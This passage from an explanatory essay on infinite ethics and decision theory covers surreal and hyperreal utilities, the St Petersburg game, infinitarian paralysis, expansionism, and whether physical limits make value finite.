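Tarsney's approach therefore keeps many sensible results of expected value theory without requiring agents to pay any price for the game. But what it requires depends on how uncertain the agent is. If each further unit of value were only one part in ten million less likely than the last, a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize would dominate the certain unit. The *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* takes our uncertainty about how much value the universe contains to be extreme, and concludes that the gamble beats the guarantee. In Wilkinson's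 argument, uncertainty about the Indus Valley made a risky option better in the same way, so the same worry arises about an agent who would change her mind if she learned more.

### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio consider a different case, in which a single payoff is infinite. They use John Conway's surreal numbers, which are built in stages, with each new number filling a gap between two sets of earlier ones. The simplest surreal number larger than every whole number is ω (omega). Unlike ∞, ω follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω + 1 is larger than ω, ω/2 is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

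If heaven is worth ω, Chen and Rubio's theory correctly makes heaven plus an apple better than heaven alone, a half chance of heaven half as good, and two heavens twice as good. But the theory covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, so it gives no value to the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many. Chen and Rubio leave infinite state spaces to later work.

Chen and Rubio also have to change the standard continuity axiom. It requires that if heaven is better than an apple and an apple is better than nothing, some chance of heaven is exactly as good as an apple for certain. If the apple is worth 1 and heaven is worth ω, that chance would have to be 1/ω, which is smaller than any positive real number. They keep a version of the axiom by allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

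In their version of Pascal's wager, the right choice depends on the evidence in a way it doesn't in the original. Suppose Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone and Apollo rewards only atheists, and that every reward is worth ω and every punishment −ω. An agent who gives Zeus a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3 and Apollo 0.1 should follow Zeus. If she instead gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, she should be an atheist.

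This sensible result disappears if the rewards are infinities of different sizes. If Apollo's reward is infinitely better than anything Zeus can offer or threaten, she should be an atheist even in the first case. This would remain true if Apollo's probability were one in a trillion, and only an infinitesimal probability would change it.

### Ord's hyperreal numbers

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives infinite values to prospects whose outcomes are all finite. It uses the hyperreal numbers, another system that adds infinite and infinitesimal numbers to the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal number is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The number 5 is (5, 5, 5, …), and the infinite number ω is (1, 2, 3, …). This ω is named after the ω of set theory but isn't the same thing. Arithmetic works place by place, so 2ω is (2, 4, 6, …). ω is larger than 5 because all its entries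 from the sixth onwards are larger than 5, and it is larger than every other ordinary number for a similar reason.

To add up an infinite series, Ord writes down its running totals and treats that sequence as the answer. This amounts to adding the terms up to the ω-th:

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it equals ω.
- 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.
- 1 + 2 + 3 + … equals ω(ω + 1)/2, the usual formula for adding the first n whole numbers, with ω in place of n.
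- 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 − 1/2^ω, which is infinitesimally less than 1.

For the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible amounts of utility in order, multiplies each by its probability, and adds the results. The game never pays 1 or 3, so those amounts contribute nothing. It pays 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/4, so each of those contributes 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, and so on. The n-th total is log₂ n rounded down, so the value of the game is log₂ ω rounded down, denoted L.

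A 50% chance of playing the game is worth exactly L/2, because every prize's contribution is halved. In the doubled game, the prizes are 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each contributes 2. But the smallest prize is now 4 instead of 2, so the total at every cutoff from 2 upwards includes one fewer prize. The doubled game is therefore worth 2(L − 1), or 2L − 2, which is two units less than twice the value of the original.

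Adding one unit to every prize causes more difficulty. The improved game's prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. Counting only prizes up to 8, the original game's expected value is 3 and the improved game's is 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, because its prize of 9 is excluded. Counting prizes up to 9, the improved game has the higher value, 3.875 to 3. The original is higher again at 16, and the improved game at 17. Which game ranks higher overall therefore depends on how we compare two sequences when neither stays above the other.

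### The ultrafilter

Hyperreal numbers settle such cases with a rule about which sets of places in a sequence count as large. Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set of places, and one represents a greater number than the other if its terms are greater on a large set of places. A collection of large sets that follows these rules is called a free ultrafilter.

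Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that many free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one. The powers of two are a large set under some free ultrafilters but not others. If they are large, Ord's sum ranks the improved St Petersburg game slightly below the original, although the improved game pays one unit more however the coin lands.

The choice of ultrafilter can make an infinite difference. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. It equals ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd places form a large set, and −ω/2 if the even places do. The same problem arises for a gamble on a fair coin in which a player wins 2 if heads first comes up on flip 1, loses 8 if it first comes up on flip 2, wins 24 for flip 3, loses 64 for flip 4, and so on, with stakes of n × 2^n for flip n. Heads first comes up on flip n with probability 1/2^n, so her expected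 utility is the same series, which is infinitely good on some ultrafilters and infinitely bad on others.

Ord prefers to accept only claims that hold on every ultrafilter and to call the rest indeterminate. For example, adding 7 to one term of a series makes its sum exactly 7 larger on every ultrafilter. This policy avoids arbitrary answers, but it also leaves indeterminate whether an extra unit improves the St Petersburg game.

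The universal prior would probably produce many more indeterminate cases. An agent who relies on it may keep changing her choice as she considers longer programs. If this never stops, which act is better depends on the ultrafilter.

### Three ways to add up the same game

Ord mentions two other ways to do the sum. The first sums over the flips in order instead of over the amounts of utility. Each flip contributes 1, so the game is worth ω, which is far more than L. Ord points out that the two methods give incompatible answers.

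The second lines up the outcomes from worst to best, as Meacham does, and adds up the contribution of each part of the line, stopping a fraction 1/ω short of the end. Ord suggests this as a possible improvement because it makes doubling work properly. It gives the game a value V, which is at least L and less than L + 1. The table applies all three methods to the same prospects.

| Prospect | By size of prize | From worst to best | By flip |
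|---|---|---|---|
| The game | L | V | ω |
| Plus one unit | almost L + 1, or just under L | almost V + 1 | almost ω + 1 |
| Half chance | L/2 | V/2 − 1/2 | ω/2 |
| Doubled | 2L − 2 | 2V | 2ω |
| Double or nothing | L − 1 | V − 1 | ω |

"Almost" here means infinitesimally less. The second method gets the extra unit and the doubling right, but it makes a half chance of the game worth half a unit less than half the game's value. Ord hopes that some version of it will give exact results for both probabilities and utilities.

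The last row shows why no version can do this for the St Petersburg game without giving up stochastic dominance. Double or nothing gives a half chance of playing the game with doubled prizes. If doubling the prizes exactly doubles the value, and halving the probability exactly halves it, double or nothing is worth the same as the original game, but stochastic dominance ranks it lower.

Adding by flip gets all three comparisons right (apart from an infinitesimal) by breaking this rule. Its values depend on how a game produces its prizes as well as on the prizes and their probabilities. That dependence would also make it hard to apply to a gamble without a natural sequence, such as Hájek and Nover's dart.

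### Infinite lives and populations

Ord's method works better when the value is spread over time, because time has a natural order. An endless life with one unit of utility every year is worth ω, and one with two units every year is worth 2ω. Removing the first year's unit from the first life reduces its value to ω − 1. These values reflect both infinite and finite changes, whereas the ordinary total is infinite for all three lives and the average stays the same when a single unit is lost.

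It also assigns a lower, though still infinite, value to an endless life whose active periods become rarer. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilization could live forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating for longer and longer between active periods. If each hibernation lasts about twice as long as the one before, the value is on the order of log ω, which is infinite but a vanishingly small fraction of ω.

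Rearranging the utilities of finitely many years doesn't change a life's value, but shifting every year's utility later does. If a life gets 1, 2, 3, … units in successive years and we put a neutral year in front, it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, … and loses ω units. Ord accepts this because the new sequence has one unit less in every year. Any method that treats a life as worse when every year is worse must rank it lower.

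A much simpler rule ranks lives the same way as Ord's policy. One life is better than another if its running total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. Some pairs remain unranked because the lead keeps changing. This is unavoidable, since any complete ranking that counts an improvement to any year as an improvement, and ignores finite reorderings, depends on the axiom of choice. Unlike this rule, the hyperreal numbers also measure how much better one life is than another, which matters for choices under uncertainty.

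For an infinite population, Ord adds up the utility inside a sphere and lets the sphere grow. If utility has the same average density d everywhere, the total is (4/3)πdω³. Suppose 99% of the people on every planet in one infinite universe are happy and 1% are miserable, and the proportions are reversed in another. Both universes have equally many happy people by the usual way of comparing infinite sets, because we could pair them off one to one. But the first universe is infinitely better by Ord's method.

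The sphere needs a starting point, but physicists don't believe that space has a special centre. The method also applies only to utility that has a location, so Ord sees no way to use it on an infinite set of people who have no locations. He expects that applying it to a realistic universe, with relativity, would need a lot more work.

Values can conflict when a life is endless and each year can also have infinite value. An endless series of years each worth ω should be worth ω × ω = ω². But a life with 1, 3, 5, … units in successive years is also worth ω², because the first n odd numbers add up to n². The second life has the same value even though it is infinitely worse in every year. Ord lists this as an unsolved problem.

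### Does this undercut the case for bounded utility?

Ord argues that many decision theorists adopted bounded utility too quickly. They saw that unbounded utility leads to infinite expected values, found that they couldn't compare these, and put a limit on utility to get rid of them. The limit also changes what we should do in finite cases, and Ord thinks it would be rash to accept that change if we can compare the infinite values.

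This is a good reply to that particular argument. The argument was already weak, because stochastic dominance and Goodsell's capped comparison both rank all three alternatives to the St Petersburg game correctly without infinite numbers.

Ord's main method doesn't answer the objection that unbounded utility breaks the countable sure-thing principle. Imagine an immortal who has one good year in year 2, another in year 4, another in year 8, and so on, with nothing of value in between. This life is worth exactly L, so the method implies that she should be willing to exchange it for a St Petersburg ticket that pays in good years. But the ticket is certain to pay only finitely many good years, and her original life has infinitely many, so she is sure to regret the exchange, much as Lin was sure to regret her trip.

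Ord acknowledges this problem and considers denying that any guaranteed outcome can have a value like L. But sparse lives seem to have such values, so Ord's best guess is that we should give up this version of the sure-thing principle when infinities are involved. That is close to Goodsell's position, and anyone who thought Lin was irrational will object to it for the same reason.

Ranking infinite values also doesn't stop tiny chances of them from dominating our choices. A one-in-10^100 chance of an eternity worth ω has a value of ω/10^100, which is still infinite and so beats every finite good. It even beats the St Petersburg game, which ordinary arithmetic treats as equal to it, because n/10^100 overtakes log₂ n a little before n reaches 10^103 and then stays ahead.

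The same thing happens between gambles whose prizes are all finite. A game that pays 4^n with probability 1/2^n has a value of at least √ω − 2 when we add by size of prize. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing it is therefore better than playing the St Petersburg game for certain. There is an endless series of still better games, each making all the earlier ones negligible.

The continuity axiom fails for these games. The 4^n game is better than the St Petersburg game, which is better than nothing, but no ordinary probability of playing the 4^n game is exactly as good as playing the St Petersburg game for certain. Any positive probability is better, and zero probability is worse. Ord thinks it reasonable either to drop the axiom or to allow infinitesimal probabilities, as Chen and Rubio do. Allowing them restores the axiom, but it doesn't help an agent whose probabilities are small ordinary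 numbers such as one in a billion.

Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical, but doubts that a better theory of infinity would fix this, because fanaticism already causes trouble with large finite payoffs. He suggests limiting what we are morally required to do. Taking the long shot might be better, and praiseworthy, but not required. This could excuse a donor who chooses bednets over positronium research. It doesn't help the woman on her deathbed, who has no obligations to anyone and only wants to know which ticket is best for her.

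## Choosing in a universe that already contains infinite value

The games in the last section had infinite value because of what they might pay. If space is infinite and has life throughout, the world contains infinite value before anyone makes a choice. This makes it hard to evaluate even simple acts with known results, such as saving one person's life.

### Infinitarian paralysis

A realistic infinite universe would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so their welfare would have no total. Joseph Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* gives an example in which infinitely many people have a welfare of 2 and infinitely many have a welfare of −1. If we count one unhappy person after each happy one, the running total grows without limit. If we count three, it falls without limit, and if we count two, it repeats 2, 1, 0 forever. The Pasadena game has a similar problem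 only because its payoffs are unlimited in size, but here the problem arises even though everyone's welfare is either 2 or −1.

In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom argued that if the universe already contains infinite value, nothing a person does can change the total. A person can help or harm only finitely many people, each by a finite amount, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged. If, as total utilitarians hold, one act is better than another only when it leads to a higher total, then saving a life, doing nothing and committing genocide are all equally good. Bostrom called this infinitarian paralysis, and wrote that it "should count as a reductio by everyone's standards."

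Even a small chance that the universe contains infinite value makes every act's expected total value infinite or undefined, as in Pascal's wager, so doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, therefore treat the mere possibility of an infinite universe as a threat to ranking acts by expected total value. Switching from totals to averages doesn't help either, because helping ten people leaves the average welfare of an infinite population unchanged.

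### Counting only the difference

The obvious fix is to ignore the total and count only what an act adds. Raising the welfare of ten people from 1 to 2 each adds 10, however much welfare there is elsewhere. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to caring about the size of the drop, not the bucket.

Tarsney and Wilkinson state the idea as a principle called Sum of Differences. To compare two worlds, we subtract each person's welfare in one from their welfare in the other and add up the results.

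| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each |

The differences add up to 1, so World 1 is better, even though both totals are infinite. This is Colyvan's method from the last section, applied to people instead of coin flips. The principle gives an answer only if the sum is the same whatever order the differences are added in. Nearly every theory that extends total utilitarianism to infinite worlds implies this principle, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory.

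A second principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences, covers uncertain choices. For each person and each level of welfare, we multiply the level by the change in the probability that the person ends up at it, then add up the products. If a donation raises Ana's chance of a welfare of 50 from 10% to 30%, and she otherwise gets 0, her contribution to the sum is 0.2 × 50 = 10. A stranger in a distant galaxy whose chances stay the same contributes nothing.

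The principle depends on people's chances, not on what actually happens to them. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations will keep producing minds forever. A person who waves her hand today slightly changes the gravitational field, which could affect which of these minds appear. But nobody has any evidence about which ones the wave makes more likely, so their chances are the same whether she waves or not, and she can ignore them when deciding.

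If an agent can predictably affect only finitely many people, she can reason as if only those people existed, which solves Bostrom's problem for her.

### Correlated choice

How many people an act affects depends partly on which decision theory is right. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and the speed of light and the eventual death of the stars seem to limit those effects to a finite region. Evidential decision theory counts everything an act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

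Carlsmith imagines someone deciding whether to give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people may be very similar to her and face almost the same choice. Because they reason as she does, her donating is strong evidence that they donate too. According to evidential decision theory, she is therefore choosing between infinitely many lives and infinitely many holidays. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the result of a procedure that similar agents also follow, reaches the same conclusion. A causal decision theorist would reply that her choice has no effect on whether the others donate.

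Sum of Differences can't rank her two options. Suppose each rescue adds 50 units of value and each lost holiday subtracts 1, with infinitely many of both. If we alternate gains and losses, the sum rises forever, but if we add 100 losses after each gain, it falls forever. Matching each donor with the person she saves would give a gain of 49 per pair, but the principle ranks one option above another only if the sum favors it in every order.

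Tarsney and Wilkinson note that if an agent treats uncertainty about decision theories like uncertainty about facts, even a small chance that evidential decision theory is right could mean that her choices affect infinitely many people's prospects. Carlsmith gives this kind of theory a much larger chance, and thinks correlated choice is a more plausible route to infinite influence than future technologies such as ones that create new universes.

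### A conflict between Pareto and impartiality

If an act can affect infinitely many people, we need a way to compare the worlds it could lead to. Two principles seem hard to reject. Under the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is the better world. Under impartiality, it doesn't matter who has which life, so two worlds are equally good if we can pair off everyone in one with everyone in the other so that both members of each pair have the same welfare.

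These principles contradict each other. The people in this example are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A every even-numbered person is happy, while in world B only every fourth person is. Everyone else in both worlds has a neutral life.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Happy in B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Neutral in A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
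| Neutral in B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are happy in A but not in B, and everyone else has the same welfare in both, so A is better by Pareto. But we can also pair each person in A with a person in B who has the same welfare, following the order of the table. Person 2 in A goes with person 4 in B, person 4 in A with person 8 in B, and so on, and we pair the neutral people in the same way. Everyone in each world belongs to exactly one pair, so B is A with the names changed, and the two worlds are equally good by impartiality.

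This can't happen with finitely many people. If there were only 100, A would have 50 happy people and B would have 25, so no such pairing would exist. The philosopher Luc Van Liedekerke published a version of the argument in 1995.

Most theories give up impartiality in this strong form. Carlsmith illustrates why with a world where infinitely many people are already suffering and a button that creates infinitely many more sufferers. The people in the worlds before and after someone presses it can be paired one to one at equal welfare, so strong impartiality makes the two worlds equally good. But nobody should be casual about pressing the button. One can still accept a weaker impartiality that is consistent with Pareto, on which swapping the welfare of finitely many people makes no difference.

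### Worlds that can't be ranked

Keeping Pareto has another drawback. The philosopher Amanda Askell argues in her doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, that anyone who accepts it for people must treat many pairs of infinite worlds as incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and they aren't equally good. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, she claims that this would affect real choices as well as contrived examples.

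A third world, C, shows how incomparability arises. It contains none of the people in A or B. Its own people are also numbered, and the even-numbered ones are happy. The only assumption needed is that renaming people in the same way in two worlds doesn't change how those worlds rank.

A and C are incomparable. Suppose C were better than A. If each person in A swaps names with the person who has the same number in C, then A becomes C and C becomes A, so A would also be better than C, which is impossible. For the same reason, A can't be better than C. Now suppose A and C were equally good. Renaming A's people as in the table turns A into B and leaves C unchanged, so B and C would be equally good too. Then A and B would be equally good, which contradicts Pareto. The same renaming shows that B and C are also incomparable.

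Incomparability can also cost an agent money, as Carlsmith shows with a similar set of worlds. Suppose a god is about to create B. She pays a dollar to create A instead, because A is better. Someone then offers her C in place of A, and later B in place of C. She accepts both swaps, since she has no view about which world is better in either pair. She is now creating B again, with a dollar less. She could refuse the last swap, but only by acting as if C were better than B, which she doesn't believe.

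A hardcore utilitarian could avoid most of these gaps by looking only at whether a world contains infinite happiness or infinite suffering. The rule would be to maximize the chance of infinite happiness with only finite suffering, minus the chance of the reverse, and to treat all worlds with both as equal. Carlsmith knows of nobody who holds exactly this view, though Bostrom discusses a similar rule. Adopting it would be much worse than leaving the gaps. Under this rule, a world where infinitely many people live in bliss but each once gets a speck of dust in the eye is no better than one where infinitely many people are tortured but each once licks a lollipop. Someone following it would even give up the first world for a gamble that almost certainly leads to the second, but has a minuscule chance of leading to a world containing only one slightly happy lizard that lives forever.

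### Expansionism

We can rank more worlds if we consider where people are, because space has a natural order that a list of people lacks. In 1997, the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing the totals inside a growing region, much as Ord does with a sphere. The region starts at a point and expands at the same rate in every direction. One world is better if, for every starting point, its total eventually gets ahead of the other's by some fixed amount and stays ahead. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius extended this to uncertain choices by using the expected value at each place.

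This approach, called expansionism, can settle the choice between the donation and the holiday. Suppose every donor lives fairly close to the person she saves. Each large region then contains about as many rescues as lost holidays, so the donation is ahead by about 49 units per donor, and its total lead grows as the region expands. Correlated choice may therefore change very little. If so, we should improve our surroundings as we would have anyway, and similar people everywhere will do the same. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doubts it, because our choices are probably also correlated with those of agents quite unlike us.

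Under expansionism, the value of a world depends on where people live. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many have a welfare of −1, and they live on an endless row of islands, four to an island. If every island has three happy people and one unhappy one, each island adds 2 to the total, and the world is better than one where everyone has a neutral life. But the same people, with the same welfare, could be rearranged so that every island has one happy person and three unhappy ones. Everyone would still have a place, because there are infinitely many of each kind. Each island would then add −2, and the world would be worse than the neutral one.

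Askell uses similar islands to show that expansionism violates Pareto for people. Suppose that during the move, infinitely many unhappy people become happy and infinitely many others stay unhappy. We can still put three unhappy people on every island. The change then benefits infinitely many people and harms nobody, yet expansionism ranks the new world lower.

Carlsmith also imagines an endless row of planets, each a utopia that never has contact with the others. Shrinking the gap between neighbours by an inch fits more planets into every large region, and the number of extra planets grows without limit as the region grows. According to expansionism, moving the planets in this way would justify creating any finite number of hellish worlds, even though nobody on the planets would notice the move.

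An expansionist can reply that we should apply Pareto to places and times instead of people. But the two versions can conflict, as in a case Carlsmith adapts from the philosopher James Cain. An endless line of immortal people all start out happy. The first person becomes unhappy forever on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. On any day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are unhappy, but each person is happy for only finitely many days and unhappy for infinitely many.

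In the mirror image of this world, everyone starts out unhappy and people become happy one by one. The first world looks better when we compare the two day by day, but the second looks better when we compare them person by person, and it is surely the one to choose if you have to live in one of them. Expansionism can rank either world higher, depending on whether the region grows faster than the unhappiness spreads.

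Expansionism also can't compare worlds whose places we can't match up, such as universes with different numbers of dimensions. Suppose one option gives a 99% chance of bliss throughout one kind of space and a 1% chance of misery throughout another, while a second option swaps the bliss and the misery. The first seems far better, but expansionism can't rank them. Still, Carlsmith says expansionism is probably his favourite of the existing theories.

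### What survives of longtermism

The usual argument for longtermism combines total utilitarianism with expected value. Because the future could contain a vast number of people, even a small change in how well it goes has enormous expected value. Tarsney and Wilkinson ask how much of this argument still holds in an infinite universe, relying mainly on the two principles above.

If we can predictably affect only finitely many people, the argument still holds, because we can ignore everyone else. They think this is close to our situation, but it isn't certain, since our descendants might learn to create new universes or perform infinitely many computations. Anything that helps humanity survive would then slightly raise the chance that infinitely many people exist.

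Suppose all those people would be happy, and a policy raises the chance that they exist from 50% to 51%. The second principle favours the policy, and no finite loss could outweigh the gain. Nearly all effects of this kind would lie in the far future, so Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that such effects strengthen the case for longtermism.

If the new population would also include infinitely many unhappy people, the sum depends on the order in which people's welfare is added, and the principle gives no answer. Attempts to improve the values of a future civilization raise the same difficulty. Suppose one set of institutions would give half of an infinite population a welfare of 2 and the other half 6, while another set would give the same halves 3 and 4. Making the first set more likely is worse for infinitely many people and better for infinitely many others.

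Expansionism could favour the first set if the two groups are evenly mixed through space, because the average is then 4 instead of 3.5. But longtermists often argue that a person's location in time has no moral importance, and expansionism makes location in space and time matter a great deal. As Carlsmith points out, expansionism doesn't imply that people nearer to us matter more, which is what longtermists most need to deny. Still, they can't assume that location is irrelevant and also use expansionism to rank their options.

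Tarsney and Wilkinson think that if most real choices turned out to be incomparable, we should reject total utilitarianism. They consider four replacements: discounting the future, giving most weight to those close to us, counting only people who will exist whatever we do, and ignoring small probabilities. All four weaken the case for longtermism, but Tarsney and Wilkinson find them less plausible than extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds. They hope the right extension will leave few real choices incomparable, but don't claim to have found it. In another version of the chapter, they call scenarios with infinite predictable effects improbable, but acknowledge that these scenarios pose substantial unsolved problems.

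The claim that infinite effects strengthen longtermism also depends on accepting fanaticism, because otherwise a tiny chance of creating new universes need not outweigh every other consideration. Accepting fanaticism also changes the argument, since, as Carlsmith (2022) observes in *A Stranger Priority?*, infinite ethics shifts the focus from the astronomical but finite numbers that longtermists usually cite to infinite effects.

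### Whether everything happens anyway

Some people have the more basic worry that, in an infinite universe, whatever we prevent here will happen somewhere else. Jonathan Knutzen's *Every History* develops this into an argument. If matter fills an infinite space and its starting arrangement varies randomly from region to region, every physically possible finite history occurs somewhere. In our history, Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the First World War followed, but in another, someone just like Princip decided not to shoot and there was no war.

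Suppose you help a woman called Ayumi. Elsewhere, someone just like you decides not to help someone just like her. If you had refused, Ayumi would be worse off, but the universe would still contain some histories in which such a woman is helped and others in which she isn't. Knutzen concludes that our choices affect our local history but never the moral quality of the world as a whole.

One reply is that our choices change how often each kind of history occurs. Knutzen rejects this, arguing that if your duplicates help in two thirds of cases, that is because of the laws of physics, not your decision. This seems right for a single decision, since changing one case out of infinitely many leaves the proportion at exactly two thirds.

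But correlated choice strengthens the reply. Suppose you think either 90% or 10% of your duplicates help, and that the two rates are equally likely, so you expect half of them to help. If your decision is a typical one, choosing to help makes the higher rate 90% likely, and you should now expect 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of them to help. Choosing not to help would lower this to 18%. For an evidential decision theorist, the choice therefore matters to the whole universe. If you already knew that the rate was two thirds, you would learn nothing about it from your decision, and Knutzen's argument would still hold.

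Another reply works even if the proportion doesn't change. The actual world is better for Ayumi than an otherwise identical world where she gets no help, and it is worse for nobody, so it is better by Pareto. Someone who calls the two worlds equally good because they contain the same pattern of histories is applying the strong form of impartiality, which also makes worlds A and B equally good. Anyone who ranks A above B should therefore also think that helping Ayumi makes the world better.

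Knutzen doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because he is more confident that we have reasons to help people than he is in any argument to the contrary. He proposes that principles about promoting value apply only to our own local history. For most choices, this would lead to the same decisions as counting only the difference one makes.

One could also give every place a weight, called a measure, with all the weights adding up to a finite number. Helping Ayumi then raises the total value by her benefit times the weight of the place where she lives, even though the proportion of people who get help stays the same. Carlsmith discusses a version he has heard but hasn't found in print. It borrows the idea behind the universal prior and gives more weight to places that a shorter program can pick out.

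This produces finite totals for many infinite worlds, but it has odd results. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Two people with a welfare of 1 in the first two places add 3/4, while infinitely many people with a welfare of −1 in all the other places subtract only 1/4. Two happy people therefore outweigh infinitely many miserable ones. The total can still be infinite if welfare rises from place to place as fast as the prizes in the St Petersburg game. Unlike expansionism, the theory also makes location matter in a finite world. If only two people existed, both happy, moving them from places 101 and 102 to places 1 and 2 would make the world 2^100 times better.

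## What a finite universe would settle

The problems in the last section came from infinite populations, so they would disappear if the universe were finite. But people make three different assumptions when they call the universe finite, and each would settle different questions.

- **The universe is finite.** All of space and time contains finitely many people and events, including those that nobody here can ever see.
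- **The region we can affect is finite.** There may be infinitely many people elsewhere, but our actions reach only finitely many of them.
- **An agent's models are finite.** Whatever the world is really like, the agent only considers descriptions of it that use finite sets.

If the universe is finite, so is the part of it we can affect, but that part could also be finite in an infinite universe. Giving an agent finite models is a design choice that someone could make even if the universe is infinite.

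If only finitely many states of the world are possible, any utility function that assigns each one a finite number has a highest value. Utility is then bounded even for a total utilitarian, who doesn't have to claim that extra lives matter less as their number grows. The bound comes from the limited set of possible states rather than from the agent's preferences, just as the bank's finite funds limit the payout in the St Petersburg game.

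### Whether space is infinite

If space curves like the surface of a sphere, it has a finite volume, and a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to where she started. If space is flat, the geometry taught in school holds over any distance.

Data from the Planck satellite and galaxy surveys are consistent with flat space, and limit curvature's contribution to the cosmic expansion to less than one percent. They don't show that space is infinite, because a small part of a very large sphere looks flat, as a football pitch does on Earth. No measurement with a margin of error can rule out a slight curvature that would make space finite.

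Even perfectly flat space could be finite. In some old arcade games, a ship that flies off the right side of the screen reappears on the left, and one that flies off the top reappears at the bottom. The screen is flat and has a limited area, but no edge ever stops the ship. Three-dimensional space could join up in the same way.

Tomasik thinks it reasonably likely that the universe is infinite (*Should We Believe in Infinity?*, 2014). Sandberg and Manheim point out that mainstream cosmology also allows a large but finite universe (*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, 2021). A universe that is finite in space could still contain infinitely many lives if it lasted forever.

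We have much better evidence that we can affect only a finite region. The effects of our actions cannot travel faster than light, and in the standard cosmological model, the expansion of the universe limits the matter we could ever reach to a finite amount.

There are two possible exceptions. The first is that random fluctuations might keep producing minds forever. Nobody can choose which of these minds appear, but Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that destroying space-time, for example by triggering the collapse of an unstable vacuum, could prevent all of them.

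The other exception is correlated choice. An evidential decision theorist also counts what her decision indicates about similar agents beyond our reach, so a finite reachable region doesn't guarantee that the impacts she counts are finite. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The upper limit of value* thinks we probably face infinite impacts for this reason.

Sandberg and Manheim reply that most arguments for such decision theories appeal to their good consequences, so it is "a bit perverse" to use the theories against consequentialism. Their reply doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory because it does well in ordinary cases still has to say what it implies in an infinite universe.

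### Limits on computation

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. The matter within our horizon, the distance from which light has had time to reach us, has an energy of roughly 10^68 joules. That allows about 10^102 operations per second. Over ten billion years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds, the total is roughly

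10^102 × 3 × 10^17 ≈ 10^120 operations.

Lloyd also estimated that this matter could store about 10^90 bits. Including gravity raises the figure to about 10^120, though this is less certain because physicists don't yet have a complete quantum theory of gravity. The higher figure relies on the holographic principle, according to which the information a region can hold depends on the area of its boundary, not its volume.

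These estimates cover only the region within our horizon, up to now. They rise as the universe ages and more matter comes into view. The number of operations and the bit count that includes gravity both grow with the square of the universe's age. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard therefore allows for 10^124 bits, which he expects to be enough for the next trillion years.

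If our world is a simulation, the figures describe the simulated world, not the computer running it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?*, says our region can hold at most about 10^122 quantum bits and notes that a computer simulating all of it would need significantly more. The universe containing that computer could have the same laws as ours but would presumably need different physical constants to allow a larger horizon.

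In a discussion of *The upper limit of value*, a commenter objects that the usual argument for thinking we are simulated assumes that our physics broadly holds in the world outside. Otherwise, we would have no reason to expect anyone there to simulate people like us. One reply is that we also simulate worlds with different laws, such as the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch squares on a grid on and off. Our physics is therefore some evidence about the size of an outside world, but it can't set a firm limit on it.

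### From finite physics to finite value

Sandberg and Manheim argue that the value at stake in our decisions has an upper limit, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They note that if the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. But in that time, the speed of light would keep us within the Milky Way and its surroundings, which have a mass of about 3 × 10^42 kilograms.

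If we turned all of that mass into people weighing 70 kilograms each, there would be about 4 × 10^40 of them. If each produced $1 million a year for the whole 100,000 years, the total would be $4 × 10^51, an average return of only about 0.08% a year on everything the world could invest today. In the longer run, the volume we can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so it can't keep up with growth at any steady percentage rate.

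Value in a broader sense might not depend on the amount of matter. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a finite region has only finitely many possible states, so the best is finitely many steps above the worst. They argue that this applies even to someone who thinks some goods are infinitely better than others.

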